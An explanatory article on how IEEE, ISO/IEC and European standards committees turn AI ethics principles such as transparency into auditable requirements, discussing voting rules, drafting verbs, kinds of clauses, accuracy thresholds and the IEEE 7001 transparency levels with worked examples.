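# How standards bodies turn AI principles into auditable requirements

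## Principles, standards bodies and audits

A standards body is an organisation whose committees write technical standards, such as those for paper sizes, screw threads and Wi-Fi, by consensus and vote. Since the mid-2010s, some of these committees have also worked on artificial intelligence, starting largely from ethical principles, which are short statements that AI should be fair or transparent, for example. These principles describe aims, but an auditor deciding whether a particular system or company conforms needs a condition that it either meets or fails.

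### Why an auditor cannot use a principle

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is a convenient example because several AI standards grew out of it. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is an international association of engineers that develops standards through its large standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). Hundreds of experts contributed to the document, whose first edition has eight principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. The transparency principle is one sentence: "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." A/IS stands for autonomous and intelligent systems, which IEEE prefers to "AI".

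Suppose an auditor has to judge a care robot against that sentence after the robot took a cup away from a patient who was still drinking. The "basis" of the decision could be the camera image at that moment, the learned model that turned the image into a movement, or the model's training data. "Discoverable" doesn't specify who must be able to find the basis or how much effort it may take. The maker's engineers might reconstruct the decision in a week by taking the robot apart, but the patient never could. "Always" covers every decision the robot will ever make, so no sample of decisions can show that it passes. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence without either making a mistake, whereas an auditable requirement should lead them to the same verdict.

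IEEE acknowledged in its commentary on the principle that different people need different levels of transparency. It named users, creators (including those who validate and certify systems), accident investigators, people involved in legal proceedings, and the public. For the user of a care robot, it suggested a "why-did-you-do-that button". For an investigator, it suggested secure storage of sensor data and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. A robot could have the recorder but not the button, and the principle doesn't specify whether such a robot is transparent. IEEE therefore recommended new standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", and IEEE 7001 was written to define these levels.

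The principle was still of some use. IEEE credits the document with inspiring fourteen standards projects, and a committee defining transparency at least knows what its definition should preserve.

### Who writes a standard, and who votes

In their shared drafting rules, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body (ISO/IEC, 2021). Their procedural rules define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026), so it does not require unanimity. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

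Who votes on a standard varies between systems. Each IEEE project uses either the individual method or the entity method. Under the individual method, according to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, people take part based on their own qualifications and experience, and each casts a personal vote. Under the entity method, organisations such as companies, universities and government agencies vote, and their representatives may act on instructions.

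A working group writes the draft, and a separate balloting group then votes on it. Anyone with an interest can join the balloting group if they are a member of IEEE SA or pay a fee. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires voters to classify themselves by interest, for example as producers, users or general interest, and no category may exceed one-third of the group. This limit should prevent makers of care robots from approving a robot standard by themselves, but it depends on voters classifying themselves accurately, though they must also disclose their employer and anyone else who funds their participation.

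IEEE approves a standard only if at least 75% of ballots are returned, fewer than 30% are abstentions, and at least 75% of those voting for or against approve it. The IEEE SA Standards Board then gives final approval, which also requires 75% of the members present. The board certifies that the committee followed the procedure and considered the objections, but it does not redo the technical work.

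The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, is made up of national bodies, each of which is the one organisation that represents its country in international standards work. A national body that commits itself to active work in a committee is called a participating member and appoints experts to the working groups. These experts act in a personal capacity, but when a draft comes to a ballot, each country has one vote and its national body decides how to cast it. A national body can therefore vote against a draft that its own experts helped write.

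A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 20 participating members vote and no other country does, a draft with 14 votes in favour and six against would meet the first requirement but fail the second, because six is more than a quarter of 20. ISO/IEC do not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. IEEE also disregards objections without comments when it calculates the approval rate.

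CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up the European committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its members are also national standards bodies, and experts join through them. The main difference is that JTC 21 does work requested by the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and it revised the request in 2025. The request covers high-risk AI systems, which are those in categories such as hiring or critical infrastructure that are subject to the Act's fullest product requirements. It lists ten topics, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and explain the law, but they do not draft standards or vote.

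It is hard to establish how far industry dominates JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, claimed that a few large companies controlled the work, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In its reply, the European Commission cited a questionnaire by a task group within JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also conceded that it has no official statistics, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. This evidence seems thin either way, particularly since a consultant with industry clients might well count as independent. A disclosure rule like IEEE's would at least give outsiders some information to check.

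### From proposal to review

ISO and IEC have the most formal sequence of stages.

1. **Proposal.** A national body or another authorised party proposes a project, and the participating members usually have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds must approve, and at least four or five countries, depending on the size of the committee, must promise experts.
2. **Working draft.** The working group writes until its experts reach consensus.
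3. **Committee draft.** National bodies comment for eight to 16 weeks. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it may circulate several drafts before the chair judges that consensus exists.
4. **Enquiry draft.** All national bodies vote over 12 weeks, under the two-thirds and one-quarter rules. A draft that passes and needs no technical change goes straight to publication.
5. **Final draft.** If the text did change, there is normally a further six-week vote, and at this point nobody can alter the technical content.
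6. **Publication.** The central office corrects errors and publishes within six weeks.

A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final-draft stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to 12 months. These rules came into force on 5 October 2026, when one common rulebook replaced several separate ones, including the supplement for JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42 (ISO, 2026). From May 2027, a "stability date" will replace the systematic review for each published document, and the responsible committee will decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document.

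IEEE follows a similar path with different time limits. The Standards Board authorises a project for four years and can extend it. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. A 60-day public review opens at the same time, and anyone can buy the draft and comment on it, though commenting doesn't give them a vote. A comment resolution group answers each comment, and any substantive change goes back to the voters for at least ten more days. A finished standard lasts ten years, during which the committee can amend or revise it.

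In Europe, the sequence starts with a request from the European Commission and includes a public enquiry, in which any stakeholder can comment on the draft. It also has an extra final step, in which the Commission checks the finished text before giving it any legal role. Its checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. In February 2025, the Commission tested the checklist on all the AI drafts then in progress. One of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements, a problem that the principles had from the start and that years of committee work had not yet solved.

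### What the verbs bind

Standards writers use four auxiliary verbs in fixed senses. IEEE SA's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* prescribes the same four that ISO and IEC use. The clauses below are invented examples for the care robot.

| Verb | What it expresses | Example | What it means for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | The robot shall record the sensor readings that precede each movement. | A missing record is a failure. |
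| should | Recommendation | The maker should keep each record for 90 days. | A maker who keeps records for 30 days can still conform. |
| may | Permission | The maker may store records away from the robot. | Remote storage is no reason to fail the robot. |
| can | Possibility or capability | A day's records can fill several gigabytes. | There is nothing to check. |

The table does not include "must", which ISO and IEC reserve for constraints from outside the standard, such as a law of nature or a national statute.

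A clause can use "shall" and still be impossible to audit. *Ethically Aligned Design* has a principle under which creators "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks" of a system in operation, which no auditor could ever confirm. For this reason ISO/IEC also insist that requirements be objectively verifiable. Their drafting rules ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective, and forbid a committee to specify a product's reliability or lifetime when no known test could verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A strict reading of these rules would keep a good deal of what people want from AI out of the "shall" clauses, at least until someone devises a test.

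Ignoring a recommendation can also have legal consequences. Writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety in standards, Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warned that a court could hold a firm to content that the standard does not make binding, on the view that the firm should have known of it. They advised committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving the matter out.

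The types of document also differ in the verbs they use. An IEEE standard contains "shall" clauses, while a recommended practice mainly sets out preferred procedures with "should". IEEE SA (2020) issued IEEE 7010, on human well-being, as a recommended practice. An ISO or IEC technical report contains only information, such as survey results or a description of the state of the art, and is not allowed to include requirements, recommendations or permissions. A supplier's claim to conform to a technical report is therefore meaningless, because the report contains no requirements to meet.

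For subjects that are still developing, ISO and IEC publish technical specifications, which can contain requirements but need less agreement than full standards. IEEE publishes trial-use standards, which expire after three years.

### Checking conformity, and legal effect

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether requirements are met. In first-party assessment, the maker of the care robot checks its own product and declares the result. A hospital that inspects the robot before buying it carries out a second-party assessment. In third-party assessment, an organisation independent of both does the checking. If that organisation audits the robot or its maker against a standard and issues a certificate, it is a certification body. The certificate is only as credible as the body that issues it, so accreditation provides official confirmation that the body is competent. Where the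 AI Act requires a third party, that party is a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated.

All of these assessors work from the published text and may have little else to go on. IEEE SA does not offer interpretations of its standards, so an auditor who finds a clause ambiguous cannot ask it for a ruling. When a committee leaves a clause ambiguous to secure a vote, the auditor has to decide what it means.

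In the EU, a voluntary standard can acquire legal effect through the presumption of conformity. The law states essential requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies for harmonised standards that supply the technical detail. If the Commission finds that a standard properly covers the legal requirements, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Authorities then presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the product does not conform. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the law. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then limit or end the presumption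 by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

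## Deciding what kind of requirement to write

Before a committee can word a "shall" clause, it has to decide what the clause will apply to. The clause can cover the organisation that makes the AI system, its development process, a property of the finished product, or the product's measured performance. The choice determines what an auditor will examine. For European standards, it also affects whether the European Commission will accept the text.

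ISO/IEC illustrate part of this choice in their drafting rules with a table. A design requirement might specify four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would set stability and strength tests that the table must pass. ISO/IEC prefer performance requirements whenever possible because they leave designers free to innovate, for example by making a sturdy table with a single steel leg.

### Four versions of one clause

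The clauses below illustrate how a committee could rewrite "The system shall be transparent" for the care robot that took away a patient's cup. None comes from a real standard, and the numbers are arbitrary.

| What the clause binds | Illustrative clause | What an auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The maker shall appoint a person to answer patients' questions about the robot's movements, and shall give that person access to the robot's records. | The appointment, the person's access rights, and a sample of questions and answers |
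| Process | Before each software release, the maker shall try out the robot's explanations on 20 patients and rewrite any that more than two of them misunderstand. | Records of the trials, and the wording before and after |
| Design | The robot shall have a button that plays a spoken reason for its latest movement within two seconds. | The robot itself, with a stopwatch |
| Performance | After each of 30 staged movements, at least 45 of 50 patients shall correctly identify the trigger from the robot's spoken reason. | The test results, or a repeat of the test |

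The organisational clause applies most widely. It would work almost unchanged for a hiring system, and it covers events that nobody could test the robot for in advance, such as an unexpected question. But the maker could appoint an excellent person and still sell a robot whose records don't explain its behaviour.

Process clauses are less common in product standards. ISO/IEC normally leave out the manufacturing process and specify tests on the final product, but they allow exceptions such as pressure vessels, whose manufacture may need to be inspected. AI seems to deserve a similar exception, because a finished model doesn't reveal how its developers tested it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from systems that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. When a developer has several images of each patient, keeping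 all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data can give a better idea of performance on new patients. An auditor would have to check the development records to find out whether the developer did this. As with the organisational clause, though, a maker could follow every step and still produce a poor product.

An auditor could check the design clause in a minute, and two auditors would rarely disagree. But a robot would pass even if its button always played "I was following my instructions." The clause also requires every maker to give the reason in speech, which doesn't help deaf patients.

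The performance clause comes closest to the purpose of the principle, because a robot that patients cannot understand fails it. The tester stages each movement, for example by putting an empty cup within the robot's reach, and so knows the correct answer in advance. But every maker would need 50 patients, and ISO/IEC warn that performance tests can be complicated, costly and lengthy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same difficulty for human oversight. It suggests that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement empirically for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. But it predicts that legislators and standards bodies will be reluctant to require such a costly test for every high-risk system.

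Performance clauses can also leave out needed requirements. The one in the table doesn't ensure that an accident investigator can get the robot's sensor records. ISO/IEC tell committees to watch for such omissions.

Committees can combine several kinds of clause in one standard. In August 2026 DIN, the German standards body, published JTC 21's draft on human oversight, part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*. Some of its clauses cover functions for intervening in the system, such as overriding an output, reversing it or moving the system to a safe state. Others cover training material, reviewers' competence and the identification of risk scenarios. The draft also includes a subclause on testing for automation bias, despite the expense. Combining clauses seems sensible, since a maker could satisfy any one of the four kinds in the table while neglecting what the others protect.

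### The Commission's checklist

A committee writing for the AI Act has less freedom than ISO/IEC's rules suggest, because its draft must also pass a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A common version took effect on 1 October 2023 for both the standards bodies, which use it to assess their own drafts, and the Commission's consultants (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). According to CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, the central office will reject a draft that arrives without a completed checklist. For the AI Act, the Commission has decided to use its own officials instead of consultants, but they apply the same criteria.

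Some criteria concern the relationship with the law: a standard should be coherent with EU legislation, and should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably. Three others bear directly on the kind of clause a committee can write, as the European Commission described them to the European Ombudsman:

- Criterion 1.2.14 asks for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.
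- Criterion 1.2.17 asks for reproducible and appropriate tests, so that anyone applying them can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Criterion 1.2.18 asks for requirements on product design and product properties, and not on an economic operator (a business such as a maker or importer) or its competence or resources.

"The system shall be transparent" fails the criteria on arbitrary choices and reproducible tests, for the same reasons an auditor could not use the principle. But it passes 1.2.18 because it is about the product.

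The design clause passes all three. The performance clause is also about the product, but its result depends on who the 50 patients are. A panel of retired engineers would probably score higher than a panel of people with dementia, so a second laboratory could not reproduce the result until the committee specified how to recruit the panel.

The process clause does not define "misunderstand", so the maker decides what counts as a misunderstanding. A prescribed comprehension test would fix that. A strict reader of 1.2.18 might still object that the clause instructs the maker, although it concerns the robot's explanations, which are part of the product. The organisational clause clearly fails 1.2.18, even though an auditor can easily verify the appointment.

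The design clause therefore does best on these criteria, even though it may do the least for the patient. The Commission could still reject it. Under the European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), officials also assess whether a standard sufficiently satisfies each legal requirement it claims to cover, and a button that always plays the same sentence presumably would not. A single failure should normally keep a standard out of the Official Journal, but in justified cases the Commission can cite the standard with a notice that excludes the presumption of conformity for that requirement.

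### Where management systems fit

Read literally, criterion 1.2.18 would rule out every management system standard, because such standards set requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. Under CEN-CENELEC's drafting guidance, a harmonised standard should not contain, for example, requirements on an operator's competence or resources. Yet CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft European standard on quality management for AI, has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission cited the final version, EN 18286, in October 2026, as the engineering portal Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

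The Commission's request seems to explain this. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (broadly, the companies that develop them and put them on the market) to have a quality management system, and the Commission asked for a standard to support that article. In its 2016 guidance, the Commission objects to management system requirements only where the request does not cover them. It makes no such exception for competence requirements, though a quality management standard that left out competence would be odd.

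In effect, 1.2.18 is a default that the Commission can set aside through its request but a committee cannot set aside by itself. To put the illustrative organisational clause into a product standard on transparency, a committee would probably have to show that the request or the Act called for it.

Even under this exception, the maker of the care robot could meet every clause on quality management without the robot itself being presumed transparent, because the AI Act treats transparency as a separate requirement.

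### How vague drafting shows

Even a clause of the right kind can be unusable to an auditor. Drafts of all four kinds tend to fail in a few recurring ways, and the October 2025 draft of prEN 18286 contains wording close to several of these failures.

The most familiar flaw in a requirement is the word "appropriate" with no criterion attached. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which is defensible in a law that relies on standards for the detail. A standard that repeats the word doesn't supply that detail. For example, prEN 18286 requires the provider to have certain outside documents "identified as appropriate" but gives no criterion for when identification is appropriate. If a draft for the care robot required "appropriate explanations", the committee could expose the problem by asking what evidence would make a robot fail.

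Listing factors to consider makes a requirement somewhat easier to audit. The same draft requires providers to supply the resources "needed" for the quality management system, and to consider at least staff, knowledge, infrastructure, security of supply and time. An auditor can check whether the provider considered time, but not whether the provider allowed enough of it.

Circular definitions are harder to spot because each definition looks reasonable by itself. A draft might define a transparent robot as one that gives adequate explanations, and an adequate explanation as one that makes the robot transparent. Drafters can catch this by checking that the chain of defined terms ends in something an auditor can observe. prEN 18286 defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, and a regulatory requirement as one that is necessary for complying with regulation.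 A provider who consults the standard to find out what the law requires is therefore referred back to the law. Other clauses set out specific duties, which limits the damage, but "quality" adds little as a test of conformity.

Some clauses require documentation but no action. Suppose a clause says that the maker "shall record every movement for which the robot gave a false reason". A maker with a thousand such records would conform and could go on selling the robot. Clauses like this use verbs such as "record", "describe" and "justify", but set no limit on what the record may show and have no second verb that requires a response. The competence clause in prEN 18286 avoids this by requiring the provider to determine the competence its staff need, ensure that they have it, take action where necessary, evaluate whether the action worked, and document the processes.

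A draft can also let the party under audit set the threshold. If the robot's explanations must be correct "at the rate determined by the maker", a maker who chooses 50% and achieves 51% passes. This failure is easy to overlook because two auditors would compare the same two numbers and agree, which makes the clause auditable in a narrow sense, but the maker's choice of threshold is still arbitrary. The usual sign is a phrase such as "determined by the provider to be necessary", which prEN 18286 uses for the documents that a provider must keep. Such wording is used because a company of five people doesn't need the same paperwork as one of fifty thousand, but it leaves the auditor little ground to object that a document is missing.

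### Who should set the threshold

One remedy is for the committee to put a number in the standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that choosing the number is never a purely technical decision, because it requires judging which errors matter and how much harm is tolerable. Their first example is a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that always answered "no melanoma" could achieve a similar score.

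A made-up example shows how the choice of measure affects which systems meet a threshold. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 patients have melanoma. System A misses ten of them and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 99%. System B misses only one but raises 60 false alarms, so its accuracy is 93.9%. A standard that required 95% accuracy would pass A and fail B. Yet anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is seven times as bad as a false alarm should prefer B, because A's errors then add up to 70 and B's to 67. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so the standard's writers would have made an ethical judgement without stating it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that even a weight like seven is controversial, since it assumes that a patient's death can be traded off against the efficiency of a health service.

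The right threshold also depends on how people use the system. In their example, a system that replaces dermatologists' regular checks of high-risk patients would have to outperform the dermatologists, while a lower standard might suffice for one that supplements visits to a general practitioner. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across the range of systems the AI Act covers.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness (how well a system copes with disturbed or unusual inputs), recommends clear requirements that still let providers select the relevant tests, metrics and thresholds. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) observes that standards bodies confine ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports, which cannot contain requirements. It attributes this partly to a perception that the bodies lack democratic legitimacy.

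But somebody still has to decide whether system B is good enough. If the committee doesn't, the firm will, and then an auditor or a public authority will have to accept or reject its decision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think harmonised standards on accuracy will probably concentrate on procedure and leave the main choices to providers and ultimately to enforcement agencies. This hardly seems an improvement, because the firm has a commercial interest in a low threshold and, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, outside assessors may have limited access and resources.

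Leaving the threshold open also conflicts with the Commission's rules. Under its 2016 guidance, a standard is defective if it supplies "only an assessment method" without the result to achieve, or if it gives the operator a choice that the legislator did not provide. CEN-CENELEC likewise tell committees not to let users of a standard decide the specification. These rules might allow a provider to choose the threshold where the law itself leaves the choice open, but a committee could not count on that.

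The case against uniform thresholds is convincing for a standard that covers every high-risk system, which is largely what the Commission requested, but much weaker for a standard on a single product. A committee working only on melanoma detectors could set one threshold for systems that replace dermatologists and another for systems that assist general practitioners. These thresholds would still be value judgements, but doctors and patients could comment on them before anyone relied on them.

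ISO/IEC's drafting rules offer a partial compromise. A standard can let the supplier choose a value if the supplier states it and the standard specifies how to measure it. For the care robot, the committee could fix the 30 movements and the method of recruiting the panel, leave the pass mark open and require the maker to publish the score. Hospitals could then compare robots and decide for themselves what score to accept. But ISO/IEC do not accept this approach for health and safety requirements, so it would not work for a melanoma detector or for robot movements that could injure someone.

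For these, the committee would have to choose the number itself. A committee that sets a pass mark for melanoma detection is deciding how many missed cancers are tolerable, so outsiders would have good reason to ask who its members are. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

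## Breaking transparency into levels that can be tested

IEEE wrote IEEE 7001-2021 to turn the transparency principle in *Ethically Aligned Design* into conditions an assessor can check. It covers physical systems such as driverless vehicles and care robots, and software such as programs that recommend a medical diagnosis. IEEE (2022) published the standard on 4 March 2022 and offers it for free.

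Winfield, Booth and colleagues had already described the draft and the working group's reasoning in *IEEE P7001* (2021). Their account abbreviates the levels and in part covers only robots, so the published wording may differ.

### One definition, five audiences

Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency. They found no agreement on its meaning in such guidelines or among academics, and concluded that the standard only needed a definition that worked for its own purposes.

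The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from an autonomous system, or its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest (neither false nor deceptive), relevant to "the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and presented in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to that stakeholder. Because the information can come from the designers, a manual or a record of development decisions can count.

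Explainability is the part of transparency that concerns how far non-experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making. A spoken reason that a patient can follow contributes to both, while sensor readings that only an engineer can interpret contribute to transparency alone.

The group divided stakeholders into five audiences, which closely match the groups named in *Ethically Aligned Design*, because their needs differ.

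- **Users** need to predict what the system will do, so that they trust it neither too much nor too little.
- **The public and bystanders** share spaces with these systems, may appear in their recordings, and take part in debates about which ones to allow.
- **Safety certifiers** need evidence of how the system makes decisions, and they need more of it for a vehicle's autopilot than for a music recommender.
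- **Accident investigators** have to reconstruct what happened before and during an accident.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** have to interpret the investigators' findings, and may also want to know how well the maker runs its business.

### The ladders

The draft rates a system separately for each audience, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the maximum achievable. The assessor decides only whether the feature described at a given level is demonstrably present. The table paraphrases every level for accident investigators, and its last column gives illustrative evidence about the care robot that took away a patient's cup.

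| Level | What the draft asks for | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | The robot should have a device that records its surroundings before and during an accident and can play the recording back. | Playback of a staged incident |
| 2 | The robot should log its sensor inputs, users' commands and the outputs to its motors, with the date and time of each. | A log that matches a staged movement the assessor has timed |
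| 3 | The log should also follow an existing open or industry standard and include high-level decisions. | A check against the named standard, and an entry such as "clear the table" |
| 4 | The log should also give the reasons for those decisions. | A reason beside each decision, such as "cup empty" |
| 5 | The designers should also supply tools that help investigators visualise the log. | The staged incident, displayed in the tool |

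Winfield and colleagues describe every level as a requirement, although most of their abbreviated definitions use "should", which normally marks a recommendation. The levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3.

After the cup incident, a level 1 recording would show the arm reaching towards a patient who was still drinking. A level 2 log might add that the camera had a clear view of the cup and that nobody had given a command. Only a level 4 log would include the robot's reason, for example that it had classified the cup as empty. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes a similar limitation in driverless cars whose simple recorders showed what went wrong but not why.

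For users, level 1 is a manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 turns the manual into an interactive visualisation or simulation. At level 3, the robot can answer "why did you just do that?" in speech or text. At level 4, it can answer "what would you do if...?", so a patient could ask what would happen if they fell or forgot their medicine. The draft did not define level 5 for users of robots, but according to IEEE SA the published standard has five levels for every audience.

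The users' levels are not cumulative, since a maker could supply the "why" function without a manual. An assessment therefore has to list every level that a system meets for its users, not just the highest.

The other three ladders start with things a careful maker would probably have anyway. For the public, a level 1 system is easy to recognize as a machine and identifies itself when an interaction begins. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects. Certifiers start with a technical specification and documents on how the maker tested the system. At higher levels, they may get a simulation, the source code, details of the training data, and everything they need to repeat the tests.

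The lawyers' levels start with a certified quality management system, then add an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance processes and, at level 4, complete audit trails. These conditions apply to the robot's maker, not the robot, so the European Commission's checklist would normally exclude them from a harmonised product standard.

### Why levels, and how ambitious

A committee can set testable thresholds for transparency, although, as Winfield and colleagues admit, it seems impossible to measure at first because it isn't a single physical property like energy consumption. The thresholds are based on how much an investigator can discover, from nothing at all to a detailed timeline. The group chose five levels as a compromise between fine gradations and differences an assessor could recognise.

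It kept the audiences separate because their needs are independent. If one robot reached level 5 for investigators and certifiers but offered nothing to the other three audiences, and another reached level 2 for all five, both would average 2, yet the first would leave the patient with no information. An average would also treat the levels as equal steps, which they aren't. Turning a manual into an interactive guide takes ordinary software, whereas the "why" function was beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021.

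That function was in the draft because the group chose to push designers further, after considering levels that most well-designed systems of the day could reach. Level 1 describes what good systems already had or could easily add, but some higher levels needed techniques that were still being researched. The group allowed for likely near-term advances and left distant ones, such as artificial general intelligence, to later revisions.

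This was a reasonable choice for a document meant to last ten years, but it also meant writing tests for explanations before anyone knew how machines would produce them.

### Specifying and assessing a system

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a care robot whose only transparency measure is a manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare claim of compliance misleading, and want it replaced by a statement of the level reached for each audience. The levels a system needs depend on the harm it could do, which the maker should judge through an ethical risk assessment. Winfield and colleagues recommend the assessment method in BS 8611, a British standard.

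The draft has two procedures for using the levels. A System Transparency Specification, done before or during a system's design, sets the levels the system should reach. A System Transparency Assessment determines which levels an existing system reaches.

The worked example of a specification concerns nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. nextVac visits these places and talks to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes the transparency specification, drafts a product design, and does an ethical risk assessment of it. It repeats this cycle until the design is feasible, suits its customers and deals with the risks.

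The example ends before nextVac builds anything, so it gives required levels but no measured ones. The first three columns below come from Winfield and colleagues. The last two describe an invented prototype to show how an assessment would reveal gaps.

| Audience | Required level | What this involves | Measured level (invented) | Gap (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide | 1 | The interactive guide |
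| Public | 1 and 2 | An obviously mechanical appearance, lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing, cues to where its sensors are, and public information on stored data | 1 and 2 | None |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the system and its validation, and a simulation | 2 | The simulation |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions | 2 | High-level decisions and a standard log format |
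| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails | 4 | None |

nextVac also gives reasons for some of the levels it leaves out. It doesn't plan a "why" function because the robot has only a few behaviours and will signal them with lights and sounds. It doesn't plan to log reasons because the robot's behaviours are limited and it won't learn. The maker is still choosing its own pass mark, a weakness the IEEE approach shares with a good deal of vague drafting, but a hospital or an auditor can at least dispute a written reason.

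If the requirement is read literally, nextVac could not reach the level it had specified, because Level 3 for investigators requires a log that follows an existing standard. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that no such standard yet existed for robots in general, although at least one was in draft.

The worked example of an assessment is RoboTED, a fictional internet-connected teddy bear that recognises faces and chats with children. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual for parents and an online visual guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for certifiers, with certification against a European toy safety standard, and for lawyers, because its ethical risk assessment is available to them.

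RoboTED's result for investigators shows how risk and transparency assessments can work together. The original design had no event log, so it would presumably have scored 0. The risk assessment recommended adding a recorder, and the transparency assessment puts the bear at level 2 on the assumption that the maker did so.

The same risk assessment found that a child might come to believe that the bear cares about them. The manual warns parents about this, which counts towards level 1 for users. But the levels measure the information that people receive about a system, not what they end up believing. The bear could still tell the child every evening that it had missed them, and its results for the five audiences would probably stay the same.

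### Logs or explanations

The working group discussed whether a plain log was enough or whether people needed an interpretation of it. A patient can't read a log, which is a strong argument for providing an interpretation. But an explanation that a system generates is its own interpretation of events and may contain biases or errors. Deep neural networks make the choice harder, because an engineer may be able to inspect every part of a network without understanding why it behaves as it does.

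Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it. Transparency can also conflict with privacy and security. RoboTED might reveal its owner's personal information while explaining itself, and security often relies on keeping details hidden. The group left it to makers to weigh these conflicts in the ethical risk assessment.

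Winfield and colleagues report two other difficulties. The group could not always foresee why an audience would want transparency, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it. The definitions also had to suit every kind of autonomous system while being precise enough for a yes-or-no answer. They hoped that later standards for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare, would supply the detail.

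In the end the draft included both explanations for users and logs for investigators. The international and European committees have tended to favour specified information and event records.

### The international and European route

ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy that defines items of information about AI systems and relates them to the objectives of different stakeholders. DIN's *Information technology* (2024), the entry for the draft, describes it as applicable to any kind of organisation and any use of AI. The European bodies adopted the final text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), as EN ISO/IEC 12792. A care robot's maker could use the taxonomy to work out what to tell a hospital or an investigator. A regulator or customer would still have to decide which items a maker must provide, because the taxonomy lists items without setting a threshold.

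A companion technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers explainability. It sets out objectives for a longer list of stakeholders than IEEE's, including developers, data providers and the people a system makes decisions about (ISO/IEC, 2025). It also describes explanation methods by properties such as the audience they suit.

An international standard for logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is in preparation. The enquiry draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), specifies common logging capabilities, requirements, and an information model, which is a shared structure for log entries. Makers are meant to use the standard alongside a risk management system. Once published, it might be the kind of standard that nextVac's log needed.

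The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, makes the international standard a normative reference, so some of the international standard's content becomes part of the European requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and can lead to a presumption of conformity.

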